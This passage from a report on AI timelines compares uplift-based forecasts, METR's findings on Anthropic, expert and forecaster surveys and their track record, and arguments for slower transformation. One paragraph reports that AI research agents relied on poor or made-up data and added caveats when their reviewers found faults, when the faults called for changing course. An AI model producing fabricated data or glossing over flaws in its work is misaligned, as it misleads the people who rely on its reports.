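A model based on time horizons has to say what length of task amounts to an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo's change from three years to one illustrates how loose that judgement is. Uplift avoids some of the difficulty. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made it their preferred method, and gave a simple version that needs only three numbers. AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift now is *u*, the doubling time is *D* months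 and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

*D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *D* at 5 months and *U* at 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so growth that starts in August 2026 reaches *U* in spring 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Wait | Date |
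|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 months | late 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.04 | 3.6 months | 20 | 32 months | spring 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | autumn 2028 |

The last row uses the median threshold from the full AI Futures Model, which moves the date by less than four months. The forecast is therefore fairly insensitive to the threshold, but it is sensitive to present uplift. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because it comes from METR's second trial with developers, which METR thinks understated the speedup. If 1.04 were the true figure, the Automated Coder would be almost two years further away, because AI would have to go through another 4.6 doublings to reach an uplift of 2.

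The doubling time comes largely from what Anthropic's staff reported. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecast uses a longer doubling time of about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model the staff were using by the end, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months because he also gave weight to colleagues who sensed slower growth. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, though the starting point is too high. If they have come to exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI has grown, the doubling time is also too short, and both errors make the forecast too early.

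The group also tried extrapolating revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave roughly the same date. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because one person chose the inputs to all of them. Halstead trusted the combined result less, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

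### The November forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters' probabilities that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. METR's central figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which the update estimated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

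The forecast combines several calculations:

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress continues at its new pace, without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Staff reports of uplift keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation at Anthropic | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps shifting as it has | late 2027 |
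| Uplift per point of capability | Each extra index point adds a growing amount of uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough to set off an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's finding count | February 2027 |

To build the filtered model, the group kept its old simulations and the ranges behind them but discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match a 1.7-fold speedup. Half of the remaining runs reached the milestone by February 2027. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and went on to speed up its own improvement. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs then showed slower growth leading up to November.

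Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from evidence if the model is broadly right, but a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in the model and had put 10% on a rival explanation, such as Anthropic running many more experiments. Suppose also that a report like METR's had a 40% chance under the rival explanation. (Apart from the 4%, these numbers are invented.) The model's weight is then 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the rival's is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the rival is now slightly more likely. Filtering leaves out such rivals because all the remaining runs come from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

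The surviving runs also imply a level of research taste that can be checked against other evidence. Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, suggest that Claude Opus 5 was already on a par with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But when models designed AI tests for METR in November, none of the tests was clearly useful. Models' taste on open-ended questions may well be below the level the filtered model implies.

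The six methods are also not independent, because most of them rely on the heavily redacted report by METR, on figures from Anthropic, or on both. If AI's true contribution is closer to 1.3 than to 1.7, most of these dates move later together.

### Why some forecasters did not follow

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later revised that view. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause of faster progress, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. If this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

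Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that the forecast requires. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3, which makes overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. Total uplift is higher, because the question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, about when Anthropic's progress picked up, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring what has changed since.

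This disagreement shifts the uplift formula's forecast by more than two years. With a November 2026 start and a five-month doubling time, the formula predicts an Automated Coder in March 2027 if uplift is 12, as Anthropic's staff report, and in May 2029 if it is 1.3. The later date is somewhat too late, because the formula is meant for coding, where uplift is probably higher than in research as a whole. Any date between the two is reasonable for someone who trusts neither uplift figure.

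Google DeepMind's progress is also hard to explain if AI's help with research now decides who is ahead. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic, yet its public models caught up with the leaders in autumn 2026. The company may still be behind on models it has not released.

Tadepalli's most basic objection is that METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, while the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field may need data from law, medicine or business that an AI company cannot produce internally. This objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. The AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability only roughly, as its authors acknowledge. People who expected long timelines because of that step have learned little about it from November's evidence.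 Premise 1 also depends on the step, because a company that has automated its research has not yet transformed anything outside the company.

### Forecasts for a world that does not slow down

All the forecasts since August assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other deliberate delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The November forecast also applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

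A newspaper that reports "superhuman AI researchers in 2027" without this condition changes the forecast's meaning. Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If, for illustration, there were a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and a slowdown cut the probability to 20%, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The group wants such a slowdown and has set out a plan for one in a later scenario, *AI 2040*, so its members hope their own dates will prove too early.

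The conditional forecast is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what happens if nobody intervenes. An official who used the 48% figure instead would be counting on a slowdown that might depend on their own decision.

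## What surveys of experts and forecasters say, and how they have fared

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who chose to work on short timelines. Surveys reach far more people, and most of their median dates for human-level AI fall in the 2040s or later. If those dates are right, the first premise of the critical-window argument is weak. But the respondents have mostly underestimated AI since 2024, so their past accuracy matters as much as the dates they gave.

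### Researchers' forecasts since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading journals and conferences the year before, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

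The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption and ignore whether anyone would use the machines. The milestone is harder to reach than AGI because it includes physical work.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
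|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 13-year shift therefore seems to reflect a change of mood about the field as a whole more than revised forecasts for particular tasks.

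The figure of 2047 is not the answer of the middle researcher. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a curve through them. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The same average gives a 10% chance by 2027, but one researcher in ten who was certain of 2027 could produce that figure even if all the others ruled it out. Both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

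The wording of the question has a larger effect. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of reaching the milestone within each. It gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years each would take. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years, in 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in 2040. Perhaps people who see "50 years" in a question take it as a hint about which answers are reasonable. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The shift since 2022 is still real, because even the first group's 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast a year earlier.

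### Why the same survey gave 2116

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date was 69 years later than the one for every task, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two answers make no sense together.

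Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite instructions not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

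Disruption to science can hardly explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to think a collapse very likely. The list of occupations is a more likely explanation, because it leads people to think about the hardest job they can imagine. When respondents named that job, computing and mathematics drew the most answers (91), ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56). Three years later, those are among the jobs whose tasks AI does best.

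The answers of 2047 and 2116 cannot both be right, so an official who quotes only 2047 to show that AI is coming, or only 2116 to show that it is not, leaves out a conflicting answer. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents do not explain the gap. Most researchers probably have no worked-out view of when machines will be able to do everything, and form one as they read the question.

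### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. When Grace (2024) summarised the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that the many researchers who are not worried about AI may have ignored the invitation, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that a survey with a mailing list this long can expect a response rate of around 10%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

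Only one measured response bias clearly affects the forecast dates, and it makes them slightly later than they would have been if everyone had replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest.

The choice of whom to invite probably matters more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at their company, and many have a financial interest in its success. A survey of people who publish at conferences includes many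 whose work has little to do with the largest models.

Groups also differ on how likely AI is to speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it would in six at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR's finding that one company has roughly doubled its pace does not settle the question, because the study concerned a threefold speedup across the field.

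### A survey that events overtook

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. One of the survey's forecasts was far too late. The median forecast for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the same month the survey was published.

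The forecast date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem had not been getting closer. The 2023 survey put it 27 years away, in 2050, three years after AI was expected to be able to do every human task better than people. Researchers also thought AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040.

So the researchers were wrong about which tasks are hard for AI as well as how fast it would improve. The date of high-level machine intelligence depends on the last few tasks that machines cannot do. If researchers cannot tell which tasks those are, their dates could be too early or too late. AI did the mathematics much earlier than they expected, but the wiring task could still take longer than they expect.

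### From the 2022 tournament to the expert panel

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts discussed their forecasts for several months and tried to change each other's minds. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050.

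Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. A Google DeepMind model did so in the summer of 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Both groups were badly wrong, and the superforecasters were further off despite their record on geopolitics.

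The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

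- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute first asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median expert's date was 2050. Because that date assumes that the panel will agree, it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the answers together gives approximate overall probabilities.

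| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

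The panel did not give a figure for 2030, but fitting two common kinds of curve to the three dates gives an overall chance of 3 to 5% by the end of that year. In the cost-benefit example at the start, early preparation was worthwhile only if the chance was above 10%. A government that trusted the panel and accepted the other numbers in that example would therefore not prepare yet.

The panel's dates may be later than the arrival of AGI in a looser sense. The definition requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so failure in just one can delay the date. Unreleased models do not count, and 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected AI with advanced coding or research abilities to become increasingly restricted to companies and governments. The forecast is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI has arrived. Dean Ball and Cotra could not agree on whether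 a model from late 2025 was AGI, and a large panel could take years to reach a majority. Confusingly, a footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition of AGI, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Another question in the same wave, closer to transformative AI, used the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For 2040, experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Level 9 or above therefore has a 35% chance, compared with roughly 22% for agreed AGI by the same year.

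Part of that difference comes from comparing an average with a median, because a few people with very high probabilities raise an average more than a median. But some panelists probably also expect AI to transform society before it meets the AGI definition, as Karnofsky's tests allow. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question in mid-2025, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

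### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

An earlier LEAP result became well known in an incorrect form. The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each came closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

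The share of panelists an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Someone who is sure that the world of 2030 will be ambiguous, and that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid, would answer 23% while seeing no chance of a majority choosing rapid progress. Someone else might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that every panelist will choose it. According to a commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, titotal, the physicist who had found errors in the *AI 2027* model, helped get this corrected in the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

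The eighth wave's AGI question is free of this mistake because panelists estimate the probability of a majority. But they still have to forecast how a future panel will interpret the definition, as well as how the technology will develop.

### Fixed tests on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and avoids votes by writing the tests into the questions. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It must also score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT math section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

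The harder question is the one whose date slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. It requires one system to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the parts and instructions
- average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
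- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Specific criteria like these make a question easier to settle, but they also become outdated. Exams and programming problems that looked difficult when Metaculus wrote the question are now routine for AI. The question now depends mostly on when someone builds a robot that can assemble the car and combines it, in one system, with an AI that can pass a rigorous Turing test. An AI that passed all four tests might still be unable to do all of a law firm's work, and being able to do that work would not satisfy the question. Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers, who probably follow AI more closely than most people. Their dates are earlier than the LEAP panel's, but the two groups were forecasting such different tests that this is only weak evidence about which is more optimistic about AI.

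### How forecasters did from 2025 to 2026

It is too early to score these groups' AGI forecasts, but many of their shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025, with about 18 months of results. LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table, is a set of difficult programming problems.

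| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd, well above every group's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
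| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A Millennium Prize problem | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. His own forecast for time horizons was closer, at six hours by the end of 2026. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

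Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

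LEAP's forecasts of time horizons implied that progress would slow sharply. The median expert thought an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. During the survey, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 at METR's old pace of seven months per doubling, or by autumn 2026 at the recent pace of 3.6 months. Experts who said 2030 must have expected progress to become far slower than at any time since 2019, or perhaps they did not work out what the trend implied.

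Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was not clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores therefore look almost flat for a while and then rise sharply. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

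His comparison is informal, and the six results in the table are less independent than they appear. AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, which accounts for most of the misses. A forecaster who simply assumed that everything would go faster would have done well over these 18 months, but would have done badly in a period when progress stalled. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

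### Predictions that came too early

People who expected too much too soon include some of the best-known names in AI. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger had settled 5 of its 11 predictions by September 2026 and counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
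- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI).

The ledger contains only the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair estimate of how often such forecasters are right. Some of the verdicts also depend on interpretation. Anthropic says that Claude now writes 80% of its own code, which makes Amodei's forecast look a year or two early for AI companies but much further off for the world's software as a whole.

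Todd is less critical of company leaders and finds them only a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. Applying the same correction to that forecast would put AGI between 2030 and 2040. That is a large extrapolation from a rule of thumb, and the leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress. Still, even their discounted forecast is much earlier than the surveys' forecasts.

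Some predictions can't be scored. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* makes predictions each autumn and grades the previous year's. Of last year's ten, two came true, five were partly right and three were wrong. The last of this year's nine is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, Jason Lee (2026) objects that this prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so nobody will know how to grade it.

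Forecasts that were too slow were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and AI companies' revenue, while those that were too fast were mostly about AI taking over jobs. Musk's forecast, which was also too fast, was an exception because it was about intelligence in general. This pattern fits the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy work. People underestimated how quickly AI would learn tasks that a computer can check, and overestimated how quickly that would let it replace a worker.

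### Whether good short-term forecasters can date AGI

Predicting AGI requires judging how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Benchmark forecasts test the first judgement but hardly test the second, because the benchmark itself defines the end point. Two people who both predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly could still disagree by 20 years about when AI will be able to run a hospital department. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that the whole field has too few settled forecasts for anyone to know whose probabilities to trust.

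The short-term record still counts against long timelines to the extent that they depended on slow progress. Take an expert who in 2026 held the panel's conditional median of 2050, which is 24 years away. If AI progresses twice as fast as the expert assumed, the wait falls to 12 years and the date to 2038. But suppose only half the wait was for abilities that benchmarks track, and the rest was for things that have not sped up, such as reliable robots or experience in particular professions. The wait is then 6 + 12 = 18 years, and the date is 2044. How far experts should move their dates therefore depends on what they were waiting for, which the surveys' headline dates do not show.

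If everything went twice as fast as the panel assumed, the fitted curves would give about a 12% chance of agreed AGI by the end of 2030, instead of 3 to 5%. That is just above the 10% at which early preparation became worthwhile in the cost-benefit example, but well below the 20% chance that Ord gives transformative AI within five years, and far below the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

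## The case for longer timelines and slower effects

Someone who expects transformative AI late may believe that AGI is far off, or that even very capable AI will change the world slowly. People often conflate these beliefs, but neither implies the other. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, yet he expects AI companies to do serious damage soon if they continue as they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's economic effects will take decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. A breakthrough in AI's abilities would therefore be evidence against Newport's position but little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

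### What AI still does badly

The usual reason for expecting a long wait for AGI is that AI's abilities are so uneven. In a July keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan attributed this unevenness to differences in how easily success can be verified. AI may soon make AI systems much faster and cheaper because a program can measure speed and cost, but nobody has a clear test of creativity. Narayanan said models were nowhere near making the great discoveries in which a scientist connects two unrelated fields.

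The mathematical proofs of the following autumn weaken that claim, but it is disputed how much of the idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof came from the AI. Live Science reported in September that Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Reliability has also improved much more slowly than accuracy. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent can work unsupervised. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, in which case someone has to check everything.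 METR found both patterns when it tested GPT-5 on tasks near the limit of its ability.

Models are also weak at learning on the job. A person stuck on a problem can sleep on it and come back with a better way of thinking about it. Narayanan says today's models can't do this, and research on "continual learning" mostly tries to stop them losing old skills when they gain new ones. He offers this as a hypothesis that needs testing. If he is right, it would help explain why AI can prove a theorem but struggles to run a café, where much of what a manager knows comes from months of dealing with the same staff and suppliers.

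Messy tasks without clear criteria for success are the hardest to test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt from August 2026. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work and thousands of dollars to spend. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents did all of the engineering without human help. But the original papers' authors judged the results and firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

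The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own AI reviewers found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they stopped before spending half of their budget for AI use.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the failures, such as bad budgeting, may come from the software around the model, which is easier to fix. But METR found something similar in its November tests when models had to design new tests of AI.

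Failing at one part of research can hold back the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speedup is

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

which is known as Amdahl's law. Speeding up 90% of research a hundredfold makes the whole about nine times faster. If AI can help with only half of it, the same hundredfold gain merely doubles the pace. A ninefold speedup would still be enormous, so the case for long timelines needs the part that resists AI to be large, or to stay resistant for many years.

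### Whether current methods are enough

Newport's more basic objection is that superintelligence may not be possible at all, and that if it is, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks making language models larger would not come close to achieving it. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists have been repeating since the 1960s. The idea is as old as Good's paper, but its age is not evidence against it, and METR's study of Anthropic gives it more support than it had before.

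Newport also doesn't name the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell whether any have arrived. One of his readers replied that in early 2026 the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, and that models had solved it by September.

In early 2025, most researchers in one large survey shared his doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had a panel of 24 experienced researchers work on a report, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed 475 researchers, about two-thirds of them at universities and 19% at companies (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

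The Decoder lists long-term planning, continual learning and an understanding of the real world among the weaknesses that the AAAI report identified. In addition, 60% of respondents thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. These grounds have aged differently:

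- **Long-term planning.** The results of 2026 have overtaken this objection for work that a computer can check, such as week-long software tasks and the Navier–Stokes proof.
- **Symbolic methods.** This objection looks much weaker. OpenAI's models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture a day before it was in Lean, a language for checking proofs, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The symbolic software confirmed the reasoning but did not supply it.
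- **Continual learning.** This objection stands. Nothing in the mathematics required a model to get better at a job over months.
- **Understanding of the real world.** This one mostly stands too, since proofs say little about how well AI copes with customers or machinery.

Whether the 76% were right depends on what counts as scaling. When AAAI ran its survey, companies had only just begun to train models at length on problems with checkable answers. Someone who counts that training as a new method can say the majority was right to think the old ones insufficient. Researchers who think AGI needs a new method may still expect AGI soon, because the method could come next year. The survey was about the route to AGI, so it is weaker evidence for a late date than the late median forecasts in surveys about timing.

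### From a new method to reorganized work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread and change society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can keep it under control as a tool. They count electricity as a normal technology, so the term includes technologies with large effects. In their account, AI passes through four stages before it transforms an economy, and each stage has its own limits.

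| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Unreliability, costly errors, and knowledge that firms have never written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to supervise agents | Habits, training and safety rules |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team has software made for it alone | Reorganizing firms, retraining workers and changing laws |

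Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they replaced only the engine with an electric one. They gained much more once they supplied power wherever they needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which also changed how they hired and trained workers. The whole process took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

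Turning a method into a product can also take a long time if mistakes are dangerous. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because companies could not let the cars learn by crashing. Hospitals had a different problem with a tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases in real use. It had done well in the developer's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

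If growth in computing power slows around 2030, that would delay AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on this or any other slowdown in AI progress. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology advised readers not to accept the theory because of a disappointing model or reject it because of a breakthrough.

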